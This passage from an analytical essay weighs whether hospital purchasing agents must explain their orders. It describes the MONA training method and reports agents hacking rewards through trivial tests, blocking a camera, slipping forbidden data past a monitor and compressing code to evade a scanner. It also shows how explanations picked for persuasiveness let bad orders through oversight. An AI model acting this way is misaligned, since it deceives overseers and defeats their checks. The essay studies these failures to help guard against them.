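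The agent's developer might have more power than any one hospital. If hundreds of hospitals used the same agent, a small change in how it ranked suppliers could put a glove manufacturer out of business. Lazar has a similar worry about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to help decide whether to detain people before trial. He points out that the head of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. In the hospital case, the developer would owe its explanation to the public, whatever the hospitals had agreed to.

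Part of Lazar's case does concern owners. He compares someone who understands her decisions with someone who makes the same ones by following a horoscope and happens to do well. He thinks the second person is less self-determining. A hospital that buys whatever an inscrutable agent recommends has likewise given up some control over its own affairs. But the hospital may decide that cheaper supplies are worth that loss, and if it does, it has authorised the agent.

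### Accepting a delegation without following the work

People hire surgeons and fund managers because they can't do the work themselves, and often they can't follow it either. A patient who agrees to an operation knows its purpose and risks, but she hasn't been told why the surgeon will choose one stitch over another, and she might not understand if he explained. He still has her permission to make those choices, because her consent to the operation covers the acts involved in carrying it out.

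The hospital's board could do the same. It could tell the agent to spend up to £2 million a year with approved suppliers, keep at least a week's stock of every essential item, and follow the three-quote rule for larger orders. The board can understand these terms, and if it accepts them, it also accepts the orders that fall within them, including some that nobody at the hospital could justify. Even if people can't accept what nobody can explain to them, the board needs to understand only the terms it accepted, so it doesn't follow that somebody must be able to explain each action.

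This objection defeats the argument in its original form. It does not justify every delegation, because owners still need a rough idea of what they are letting the agent do, as patients have of what surgeons do. Desai and Riedl observe that agents built on language models have no apparent limit on the actions they can generate, so an owner may understand a task well and have no idea how the agent will carry it out. For instance, accepting the task that OpenAI's agent had in Australia did not mean accepting access to non-public files. Owners can partly solve this by specifying which systems the agent must not enter and which kinds of purchases it must not make.

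Under the Restatement, a principal who delegates work keeps the right throughout the relationship to assess the agent's performance, give it new instructions and dismiss it. The board needs enough information to do these things, but a quarterly report on prices and shortages might serve it better than 2,500 separate explanations.

Defenders of the explanation rule can reply that patients trust surgeons whose decisions they can't follow because other people can. Another surgeon can review the operation, a licensing body can strike the surgeon off, and a court can award damages. The patient may never hear an explanation, but she knows that her surgeon might have to give one to people who would recognise a bad one. An AI agent has no licence that a regulator could take away, and Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well for agents that act at great speed and scale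 and whose decisions people can't interpret.

The reply is right that people rarely accept work they can't follow unless somebody else can check it. But those checkers don't examine every detail, often step in only after something has gone wrong, and don't need complete explanations. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, cites Alex John London's observation that many clinical recommendations rest on strong evidence but have no good explanation. A reviewer can still ask whether a surgeon had good evidence for choosing a treatment, even if nobody knows why the treatment works.

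Some of these checks are also available for AI agents. Courts can hold the companies that use them responsible, as happened with Air Canada, and the hospital could ask an experienced buyer from elsewhere to review a sample of orders. Other differences are harder to make up for. A patient can learn something about how a surgeon will handle her operation from his training and record, whereas a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight. That is a good reason to test the agent again after each update, but a weaker reason to bring every order to the head of purchasing in advance.

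Lazar suggests a way to tell when people can reasonably go without explanations. He considers the objection that most patients would choose a more effective treatment over one that doctors can explain. He replies that this choice makes sense in medicine because trials can verify that a treatment works, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Many uses of AI lack these features.

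The hospital can verify a lot about its glove orders because it knows what it paid and whether the wards ran out. A ten-year service contract for the scanners is much harder to verify because the hospital will have spent the money before it knows the results. Whether the agent's interests match the hospital's depends partly on whether its developer takes commission. Under Lazar's conditions, the hospital could reasonably accept unexplained glove orders from an agent with a good record and no conflict of interest, but it should want an explanation of the scanner contract.

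### Whether to require explanations at all

Philosophers have mostly discussed explanation requirements for decisions about people, such as loan refusals. European data protection law already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Taylor agrees that explanations would be valuable because they could help people check that a decision was fair and see what they might change to get a better one. But a right to explanation has to justify the burden it places on others, and Taylor raises three problems for such a right.

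An explanation should identify what made a difference to the decision, and it isn't clear that anyone can reliably extract this from complex systems. People often need a reason as well. If a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history, it matters whether the bank treats loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing or merely of wealth. Yet it may make no sense to ask an automated system for its reasons. A right to such explanations would also require far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. Taylor adds that requiring only that an explanation exist in principle would be useless, since people benefit from explanations they can actually get. Likewise, the explanation rule would do little for the hospital if "can explain" meant only that some ideal observer could.

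Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing how it works. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well this would protect fairness and autonomy. Outcomes are more useful to an owner like the hospital, which sees 10,000 orders a year, than to a loan applicant who sees one refusal. But the hospital would learn the outcome of an irreversible purchase too late to stop it, and if it learns only that shortages have doubled, it may not know what to change.

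In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen object to the explanations themselves. They call most current methods, which produce an explanation after the system has made its decision, "insincere-by-design". They argue that such explanations often fail to guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, or support judgements such as blame. If they are right, a gate that accepted these explanations would give the hospital only the appearance of an account.

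Babic and Cohen prefer to use models that people can interpret directly, where these are suitable, and to admit openly that such models may be less accurate. The hospital could use a simple formula that reorders gloves whenever the stock falls below nine days' worth. Anyone could explain the formula's orders, but it would have kept ordering from the usual supplier despite the delay.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, defends explanation by appealing to outcomes. He argues that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because in high-risk settings a person usually has to decide when to follow it. He describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. One group could revise their answers after seeing those of an AI system that was right 86% of the time. This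 group scored 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for people without the system, because they kept their own answer 72% of the time when the system disagreed with them.

People can also rely on a system too much. Buijsman cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse and spent less time on the task than those with a 75% accurate one. The hospital's gate could have the same problem, because the head of purchasing may read the agent's proposals less carefully as the agent improves.

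Neither experiment shows that explanations would have helped, and Buijsman concedes that the explanations now available typically fall short of what decision-makers need. He therefore requires people to be able to explain the final decision, not the AI system that helped them reach it. The head of purchasing could use an opaque system to forecast demand, as long as she could defend her order without referring to the system.

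Buijsman also advises against using AI to do most of the deciding while people check its output, which is how the gate works. If the hospital followed his advice for every order, the head of purchasing would make all 40 decisions a day herself, with the agent's help. That would be reasonable for a scanner contract, and his argument is mainly about high-stakes decisions. But for gloves and printer toner, she would be doing the work the hospital had bought the agent to do.

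## The safety argument for keeping agents to plans their overseers understand

The second argument for the explanation rule is about safety, so it applies even if a hospital gives up its right to an account of what its agent does. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things, gets a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Nobody has to show it how to score well, so it can find strategies that no human has thought of. That is welcome if the reward measures exactly what people want, but if the reward is slightly wrong, some of the highest-scoring strategies may be harmful. An overseer who can't follow a strategy can't tell whether it scores well because it does what people want or because it exploits the mistake in the reward. Supporters of the rule conclude that developers should keep agents to strategies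 their overseers can follow.

Suppose the developer of the hospital's agent trains it on a score that rises when the hospital spends less and falls whenever the nightly stock count finds an empty shelf. The agent starts ordering syringes in odd quantities on odd days, and its score goes up. The head of purchasing can't tell from the score whether the agent has found a pattern in the suppliers' prices or has timed the deliveries to arrive just before the count, so that the wards run out every afternoon but the nightly count never records the shortage.

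*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and proposes a way of training agents based on it. The paper notes that the usual remedy for a faulty reward is to correct it after somebody notices bad behaviour. This works only if somebody does notice, knows how to fix the reward without spoiling the agent, and can replace the agent before it does serious damage. The paper compares the strategies that human experts understand to the area under a spotlight. Other researchers try to widen the spotlight by helping people evaluate more of what AI systems do, whereas *MONA* aims to train agents that have no incentive to use strategies outside it.

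### Move 37

Their example of a strategy outside the beam comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to control more of the board. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo improved by playing thousands of games against different versions of itself. In March 2016, it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles.

On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone in open space on the right of the board. One commentator thought the move was original and, according to Google Arts & Culture, rechecked his screens in case there had been a mistake. Gigaom puts the chance that a human would have played there at 1 in 10,000. Lee, AlphaGo's opponent, studied the board for a while when he returned to the table, and later called the move "creative and beautiful". It proved critical to AlphaGo's win in that game, and AlphaGo won the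 match four games to one. Ten years later, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that the move had signalled that AI was ready to start on real scientific problems.

Nobody had to understand AlphaGo's Move 37 to find out whether it was good. The rules of Go define winning completely, and winning is all the players want, so a strange move that helps to win is a good move. Spectators can't always tell at the time whether a move is good. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, describes an early move in the fifth game that looked like a mistake but might have been creative and effective. Spectators could still wait for the result, and they can now check moves with stronger programs. Filan (2025), who interviewed David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, notes that modern Go programs rate Move 37 as correct, though not all of AlphaGo's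 odd moves.

The hospital has no score that captures everything it wants from purchasing. Low spending and full shelves are signs of good purchasing, but a score based on them leaves out whether the gloves tear and whether there is enough stock for an epidemic that may never come. A strange order that raises the score might be a good decision that people don't yet understand, like AlphaGo's Move 37, or it might sacrifice glove quality or emergency stock. Waiting for the result won't show which it is if the hospital judges the result by the same faulty score.

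This part of the argument is weaker where the hospital has other evidence. Nurses will complain about torn gloves whatever the score is and whether or not anyone understands the agent's strategy. The argument is most convincing for harms that would stay hidden or show up too late to undo.

### How MONA changes what an agent learns

Google DeepMind released MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) in January 2025, and Farquhar and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year. It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning only in which rewards count when training adjusts the agent's choice of action.

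At step $i$ of a task, the agent is in some situation, or state, $s_i$. It takes an action $a$ and gets a reward $r(s_i,a)$. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to choose the action that maximises this reward plus all the rewards it can expect afterwards:

$$\arg\max_a \left( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]\right)$$

Here $T$ is the last step, $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected value, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the rewards are added together, the agent learns to accept a poor reward now for a large one later, whether or not anybody else can see how the two are connected.

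MONA removes the sum and puts the overseer's forecast in its place:

$$\arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \right)$$

The immediate reward is $r^I$, and the approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is "myopic" because it covers only the current step, and the approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer considers later steps. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer has rewarded steps she expects to be useful later.

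Suppose the hospital's agent buys gloves in two steps: it writes a specification, then buys the cheapest gloves that meet it. The head of purchasing scores the specification from 0 to 1 for how useful she expects it to be, and the accounts department scores the purchase for the money it saves. She gives a strict specification, which includes a tear test, 0.9, and the resulting purchase scores 0.3. She gives a loose one only 0.7, but the resulting purchase scores 0.8 because the specification allows cheaper gloves that tear.

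Under ordinary reinforcement learning with $\gamma=1$, the strict specification earns 1.2 and the loose one 1.5, so the agent learns to write loose specifications. Under MONA, the strict one earns 0.9 and the loose one 0.7, so the agent learns to write strict specifications. At the second step, MONA still rewards it for saving money, so it buys the cheapest gloves that pass the tear test. The head of purchasing doesn't have to foresee torn gloves for this to work, as long as she judges the loose specification slightly worse.

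Reward hacking means scoring well on the training measure by doing something the designers did not want. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step when the agent gets a high total reward by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which were needed together because neither was enough alone. The loose specification is an example, since writing it saves no money until the agent buys cheap gloves, which a strict specification would have ruled out.

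MONA prevents this only if the overseer's approval does not depend on what happened after the agent acted. She may think for weeks, commission research or listen to the agent's reasons. But if she waits for the accounts and then raises her score for the loose specification because it saved money, the later reward reaches the agent through her approval, and the agent again learns to write loose specifications.

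Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the incentives this creates. They draw the task as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards its choice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, they run only through the current state, the immediate reward and the current approval. So when the agent writes the specification, training gives it no incentive to set up next month's savings, but does give it an incentive to influence the head of purchasing's opinion, if necessary by misleading her.

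The theorem covers only what training rewards. An agent could still happen to take a first step that looks good to the overseer and also makes a later hack possible, or it could have picked up goals of its own elsewhere in its training. Farquhar and colleagues found no general proof that a shorter horizon is safer or scores lower. In one of their small examples, an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91 points, while one that looks a single step ahead gets 91 by luck. They argue informally that accidental hacks are unlikely, because long-term hacks that look good and turn out badly are hard to find without searching for them. That seems plausible for one glove order, but less so for a system that many hospitals use millions of times.

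### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues first tested MONA on programming problems. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for each problem, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote a program to solve it. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The agent received a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length, so it helped set the standard for its own later work, as with the glove specification.

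The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning with the same rewards. The researchers trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were cheating. For a problem that required sorting a list of numbers, one wrote ten identical tests, each using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agents scored higher on the reward used in training, but the MONA agents did better on a separate set of good tests.

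The set-up was rather artificial, because Gemini already solved such problems well. To leave training something to improve, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this affected what it learned in subtle ways. Filan raised the more basic doubt that if the scoring model had rewarded only correctness, ten copies of a trivial test would have earned full marks, and MONA would have given the agent no incentive to write better ones. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably also gave higher marks to thorough tests, although nobody had told it to, and that a human judge would do the same. He conceded that the researchers had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

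Both kinds of agent had the same scorer, so the experiment shows that the later reward caused the cheating. But it doesn't establish how MONA would do with a worse scorer. If the head of purchasing had given both glove specifications 0.9, the agent's choice between them would have depended on its habits before training.

The second experiment used a much simpler agent, which moves around a four-by-four grid and can push two boxes into a hole. It gets a point for each box and loses 0.01 points for every move, with a limit of 50 moves. Its designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera pointed at the hole ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for a second point.

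The researchers based the approval on a calculation of how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position. When training looked only one move ahead, the agent pushed in one box as intended, but agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera. MONA also does more than keep agents from discovering the trick. When the researchers started MONA training from a neural network that always cheated, it unlearned the cheating.

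To imitate an overseer with poor foresight, the researchers added random errors to the approval. The larger the errors, the less consistently the agent with the one-move horizon did its job. Even with large errors, though, the researchers could find a longer horizon at which the agent did well and left the camera alone. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval. Most of the safety here seems to come from the short horizon, and most of the competence from the approval. The researchers could find a good horizon in the grid because they knew what the hack was. A developer who doesn't know would have to guess, and Farquhar and colleagues advise guessing conservatively.

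In a third experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training led a model to slip forbidden information past a monitor, and MONA prevented this. The researchers used the same task to test approval that depends on outcomes. After the agent's first step, a frozen model, which no longer learned, completed the task, and the researchers used its result as the approval. The hacking came back, although the agent was still trained to look only one step ahead, because it had learned to write its first step in a way that steered the frozen model. This result supports the ban on observed outcomes. It also shows how easily a developer could break the ban by accident, since an obvious way to judge a step is to try it and see what happens.

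Real developers seldom have a perfect table of approvals, so Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the camera grid to test approval from a learned model. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other whether it belonged to the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

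| Training method in the camera grid | Training steps | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | about 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | about 1 million | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 1,536 | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures in the first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they confirm that team's findings but don't independently replicate them. The last row is Heath's own result. The agent there looks safe, but as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original, and most settings had only a single run. With more training, the agent might have become competent or started to block the camera. The result still shows that good approval can't be taken for granted, even in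 a game with two boxes.

### Approving a step and being able to explain it

MONA and the explanation rule share a goal but work at different times. MONA changes what an agent learns during training, and nobody has to check its orders once the hospital is using it. The explanation rule stops orders that the head of purchasing can't explain, without changing the agent. MONA could spare her from reading 40 explanations a day, while the rule could catch a strange order from an agent whose training had gone wrong.

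The gate could also make training worse. If the developer rewarded the agent for getting orders through and used ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to disguise the orders she would have stopped. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar danger with an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A scanner catches the code at first, but if developers penalize the agent in training for setting off the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the code so the scanner misses it.

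How much an overseer must understand before approving a step depends on how she decides whether to approve it. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of deciding, roughly from safest to least safe. For the head of purchasing, they are as follows.

| How she arrives at her approval | What she has to understand |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the job herself after this step | The whole plan |
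| She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Why the step should help |
| She asks a research team, or a market in which people bet on the result | Only whether she can trust their prediction |
| She finishes the job herself in a simulation and uses the score | Her own later steps, but not why they scored well |
| The agent finishes the job in a simulation | Nothing about the plan |
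| The agent finishes the job in reality, and she uses the actual reward | Nothing about the plan; this is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting a step's usefulness will often be the right way to decide on approval, and they treat the approval in their main experiments as this kind. This method comes close to the weak version of the explanation rule, since the overseer approves a step only to the extent that she can see why it helps. Requiring that she be able to finish the whole job herself would be stricter and would exclude any plan she could not have carried out. None of the six methods requires a process explanation. MONA is meant to work even if the agent knows of a hack that the overseer could never detect, provided that training doesn't reward the agent for using such a hack.

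Still, an approval is only a number. The head of purchasing could give a specification 0.9 because she has a reason to think it useful, because she has a hunch, or because the agent's last ten specifications were good. MONA treats all three the same, but only the first would satisfy the explanation rule.

The experiments also didn't test understanding. In the programming task, the approver was a language model following a scoring guide, and in the camera grid it was a table of numbers. Random errors in the table poorly imitate an overseer who systematically misunderstands something. The results are good evidence that, in simple settings, ignoring later rewards prevents multi-step hacking. They don't show whether an overseer who can explain a step gives safer approval than one who merely likes it.

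Filan describes a case where this difference would matter, in which an overseer correctly predicts that a step will lead to a high reward but doesn't foresee that it will do so in a bad way. If she didn't predict the reward, she would have no special reason to approve the step, and if she foresaw the bad way of getting it, she would refuse. Suppose the agent proposes to hand glove buying to a broker who keeps a share of whatever he saves. She can predict that he will save money, because his pay depends on it, but not that he will do it by buying gloves that tear. Her approval then rewards the agent for setting up the hack.

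Lindner agreed that this could happen and said the team had no general way of designing approval to avoid it. He thinks it will be rare, because someone who can predict a result so well can usually see how it will come about. But people who hire specialists predict results without knowing how the specialists will achieve them, so it may not be that rare. Requiring an explanation would help, because a head of purchasing who predicted that the broker would save money would find that she couldn't explain how.

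People might have approved Move 37 before they could explain it. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find the move difficult or impossible to learn, because the foresight behind it surprised humans. Filan is less sure, because Lee didn't dismiss the move and the commentators thought it unusual but seemed to get the idea. He thinks a strong amateur would have scored it low but a top professional might have scored it high, though he doubts that the professionals understood why it was the best move. A panel of professionals might therefore have approved it under MONA, while a rule requiring them to justify it against the alternatives could have blocked it.

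For this reason MONA doesn't confine an agent to what its overseer could do herself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the score an expert would expect to reach after it, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. Lindner compares this with supervising students, where he can often recognise a research proposal as excellent even when he couldn't have thought of it. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a player at the level of a good amateur to see how far it gets beyond that level, and Lindner liked the idea. An experiment of this kind would give better evidence of how much MONA reduces performance than the camera grid does.

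### Where MONA stops working

MONA does not address reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the test inputs and returned the expected output for each, without solving the problem. This required no preparation in earlier steps, and a penalty on long programs, rather than MONA, discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step tricks are easier to catch than multi-step ones, because the agent has fewer ways to mislead an overseer and less chance to lead her into unfamiliar situations.

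That depends on the size of the step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. A glove order probably qualifies, but a ten-year service contract for the scanners probably doesn't, even though it is also a single purchase. The developer could divide the negotiation into smaller steps and have her judge each one, but signing the contract would still commit the hospital to all ten years at once.

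Developers who use the method also give up good strategies that no overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for future systems far more capable than people, where a harmful strategy could be disastrous. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they considered those systems too weak, and their uses too low in stakes, to justify it. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures of some kind and don't trust their monitors to catch them all.

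This advice assumes that people will probably notice reward hacking and correct it before it does catastrophic harm. The Medicare episode did little harm, but OpenAI didn't notice it for weeks. The evidence for MONA is also limited. Lindner told Filan that nobody would build a coding agent the way his team did, and that he most wanted to see a realistic demonstration next.

### Plans for people to choose among

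An earlier proposal also tried to keep AI to plans people can follow, but by taking away its ability to act. In *Suggestion for safe AI structure (Curated Transparent Decisions)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gregory (2023) imagined an AI that only writes out its reasoning, as a chart of linked steps that ends in recommended actions. Training would reward it for accurate facts, sound logic and completeness, but would not penalize terrible recommendations or reward it when people adopted its plan. Other systems would add the expected consequences, check the logic and remove harmful steps. A conventional program or a human researcher would then carry out the remaining steps. Gregory later suggested having the AI submit several plans of decreasing power, so that people could pick a safe one.

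Gregory's design gives the AI no incentive to hide a bad plan, because it earns as much for describing the plan openly. Under MONA, the overseer's approval is part of the reward, so an attractive plan earns more than an honest but unattractive one. However, Gregory's AI might accept a lower reward for one plan to gain resources that would bring higher rewards for later plans. Gregory acknowledged this problem in reply to a critical comment, admitting that the design only "kicks the can down the road". The problem is multi-step reward hacking, which MONA's one-step horizon addresses directly. A developer could in principle combine the two designs by rewarding the AI for an accurate and complete plan and ignoring everything that happens afterwards.

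Somebody would still have to judge whether the plan was accurate and complete. One commenter objected that building a component that could reliably remove harmful steps would already mean solving almost the entire problem. Another doubted that anyone could check the logic of plans about messy real situations. With the hospital's cooling pump, for example, it is easy to check that "the pump is failing, so buy another" follows. But the scanner engineer would have to confirm whether the pump is failing, and checking the logic would not reveal that the plan had left out the maintenance contract.

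Gregory also worried that a sufficiently capable AI might suggest only plans that people would refuse, which would make it "a very expensive rock". If people then reworded their questions until the plans became acceptable, they might gradually train it to write plans that merely sounded safe. The hospital could have a mild form of this problem. Its agent also submits proposals for a person to approve or reject, and each time the head of purchasing sends one back, the agent's developer learns something about what she will accept.

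## Explanations chosen because they persuade

A developer that learns what the head of purchasing accepts can train the agent to propose better orders, or to write more persuasive explanations for the orders it would have proposed anyway. Either kind of training gets more orders approved, because she approves an order when its explanation convinces her. But the most convincing explanation may not be true, and if she approves bad orders because they are explained well, the explanation rule takes up the hospital's time and gives it little protection.

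### Christiano's indifferent experts

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discusses this problem in *Human arguments and AI control*, an essay on the website Arbital. He considers defining an action as good to the extent that he would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. He contrasts this with what he would judge after extensive, idealized reflection. Reflection is the better ideal, but the first definition is easier to act on, because developers can train AI systems to write explanations. This definition is close to the weak version of the explanation rule, except that it also requires the case against the action.

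An overseer of systems trained in this way would have to tell good actions from bad ones by reading explanations that training had selected for persuasiveness, not for honesty or helpfulness. Most explanations of an unnecessary glove order would show that it was unnecessary, for example by mentioning the full storeroom. But a bad order would still be hard to catch, because the overseer would see only the most persuasive explanation, and even that one would have to fail to convince them.

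Christiano thinks the explanations would have to teach the overseer unfamiliar concepts and give her the evidence for and against a conclusion. He doesn't claim this is possible, even in principle, because a system may reach conclusions it can't convincingly justify to anyone else.

He suggests studying the question with people. In his example, a consumer wants advice on financial products from professionals who care neither about her nor about the truth. She knows little about finance and has little time, but she controls what the professionals get paid for, much as developers control what an AI is rewarded for in training. The question is whether she can arrange their pay so that she decides nearly as well as they would if they cared. Researchers could test this with a few experts, a judge who doesn't know the field, a difficult question and a few hours.

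The model may make the problem look easier than it is. Christiano notes that human experts may stay polite and fairly honest even when they would earn more by misleading the judge, and that AI systems' thinking may be much stranger to the judge than the experts' thinking is. But the hospital has one advantage over the consumer in the model, who has no means of control except pay. The hospital's head of purchasing can go to the storeroom and count the gloves.

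### What selection does to a gate

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 proposals a year, of which 100 (1%) are bad for the hospital and 9,900 are good. Each comes with one explanation, and the head of purchasing approves 95% of the good proposals and 2% of the bad. She therefore approves 9,405 good orders and 2 bad ones, so about 0.02% of approved orders are bad. If every proposal went through, 1% would be bad.

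Now suppose that for every bad proposal the agent drafts 50 explanations and submits the one she will find most convincing. If each draft has an independent 2% chance of convincing her, the chance that at least one of them would is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

She now approves about 64 of the 100 bad orders, and about 0.67% of the orders that go through are bad. She is judging each explanation exactly as carefully as before. The gate still stops 495 good orders, but it stops only 36 bad ones instead of 98. (If the good proposals get 50 drafts as well, she approves practically all of them, and the bad share is still about 0.64%.)

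It matters here whether the drafts are independent. An average chance of 2% could mean that every bad order has a small chance of fooling her with each new draft, or that a few bad orders would fool her under almost any description while the rest never would. She is fooled equally often in both cases when she sees one explanation per order, but much more often in the first case when she sees the best of 50.

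| The 100 bad orders | Approved with one explanation | Approved with the best of 50 | Bad share of approved orders (best of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each draft has a 2% chance for every order | 2 | 64 | 0.67% |
| 50 always fail; each draft has a 4% chance for the others | 2 | 44 | 0.46% |
| 90 always fail; each draft has a 20% chance for the others | 2 | 10 | 0.11% |
| 98 always fail; 2 always pass | 2 | 2 | 0.02% |

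An unneeded order always fails if she checks something that wording can't change. If she counts the gloves before approving any glove order, 50 explanations of why the hospital is running out are no better than one. So the more the gate relies on records and storerooms rather than prose, the better it protects against explanations chosen because they persuade.

Fifty independent drafts is also a crude model of training. The 64% figure is too high in that the agent can't know exactly which draft she will like best. But training builds on whatever worked before, so after thousands of approvals it may have found explanations she likes much more than the best of 50 random drafts.

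None of this requires anyone to intend to deceive the hospital. The agent may not know that an order is bad. A developer might try several versions of the agent's instructions, keep the one that gets the most approvals, and so select for persuasion without meaning to.

The gate can also select for persuasive explanations. When the head of purchasing sends an order back, the agent returns with another explanation, as it did when she objected that the old cooling pump was already working again. If each explanation has a 2% chance of getting a bad order approved, five attempts raise the chance to nearly 10%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what agents may do, recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the head of purchasing could rule out buying any pump this month, the agent would gain nothing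 by thinking of another reason.

### How people respond to explanations

The calculation assumes that a well-chosen explanation can get a bad order approved. There is good evidence that explanations make people accept more AI answers, including wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an invented language model. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

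Participants who saw an explanation or sources were more confident and less likely to ask follow-up questions. This is worrying for the hospital, because a question about the quantity stopped the order for 60,000 gloves. But a bad explanation can be useful if its faults are visible, since participants relied on wrong answers less when an explanation contradicted itself than when they had no explanation.

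*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gave participants an incentive to judge AI answers correctly. They still accepted more answers when they could read the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. With the full reasoning, they accepted 64.5% of answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong. With a summary of the reasoning, they accepted 58.5%, and 43.6% of those were wrong. These error rates depend partly on how many wrong answers the researchers included, so the rate among glove orders could differ.

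Expertise doesn't reliably help. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which 11 AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular tools that chart what a model relies on. They often misread the charts and trusted them too much, even when the researchers had manipulated the output to make no sense. A survey of about 200 other professionals found similar confusion. The main study was small and the tools are old, but the tools offer something like process explanations, so the strict version of the rule may have the same weakness.

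Some evidence even suggests that false explanations have an advantage. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a study with 1,199 participants, found that explanations supporting the wrong verdict on a news headline changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. They suspect that novelty and emotion explain the result, and explanations of glove orders have less room for either.

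People in these experiments read a limited number of explanations, but the head of purchasing gets 40 every working day. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions may do so from fatigue rather than preference, so a developer that trains on her approvals may be training partly on her fatigue.

### How persuasive AI has become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on how well AI systems argue when their only task is to persuade. Researchers mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran the experiments, which involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The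 human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a later experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p.

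The advantage seems to come from making more claims. An AI system made about 37 factual claims in a conversation. When the researchers held it to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly detect false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that it had made things up.

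The researchers told these systems to persuade, and participants were discussing policy with no records at hand. An overseer who can look up the stock level is in a stronger position. The average shift had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. This fading wouldn't help the hospital, which pays for an order soon after the head of purchasing approves it.

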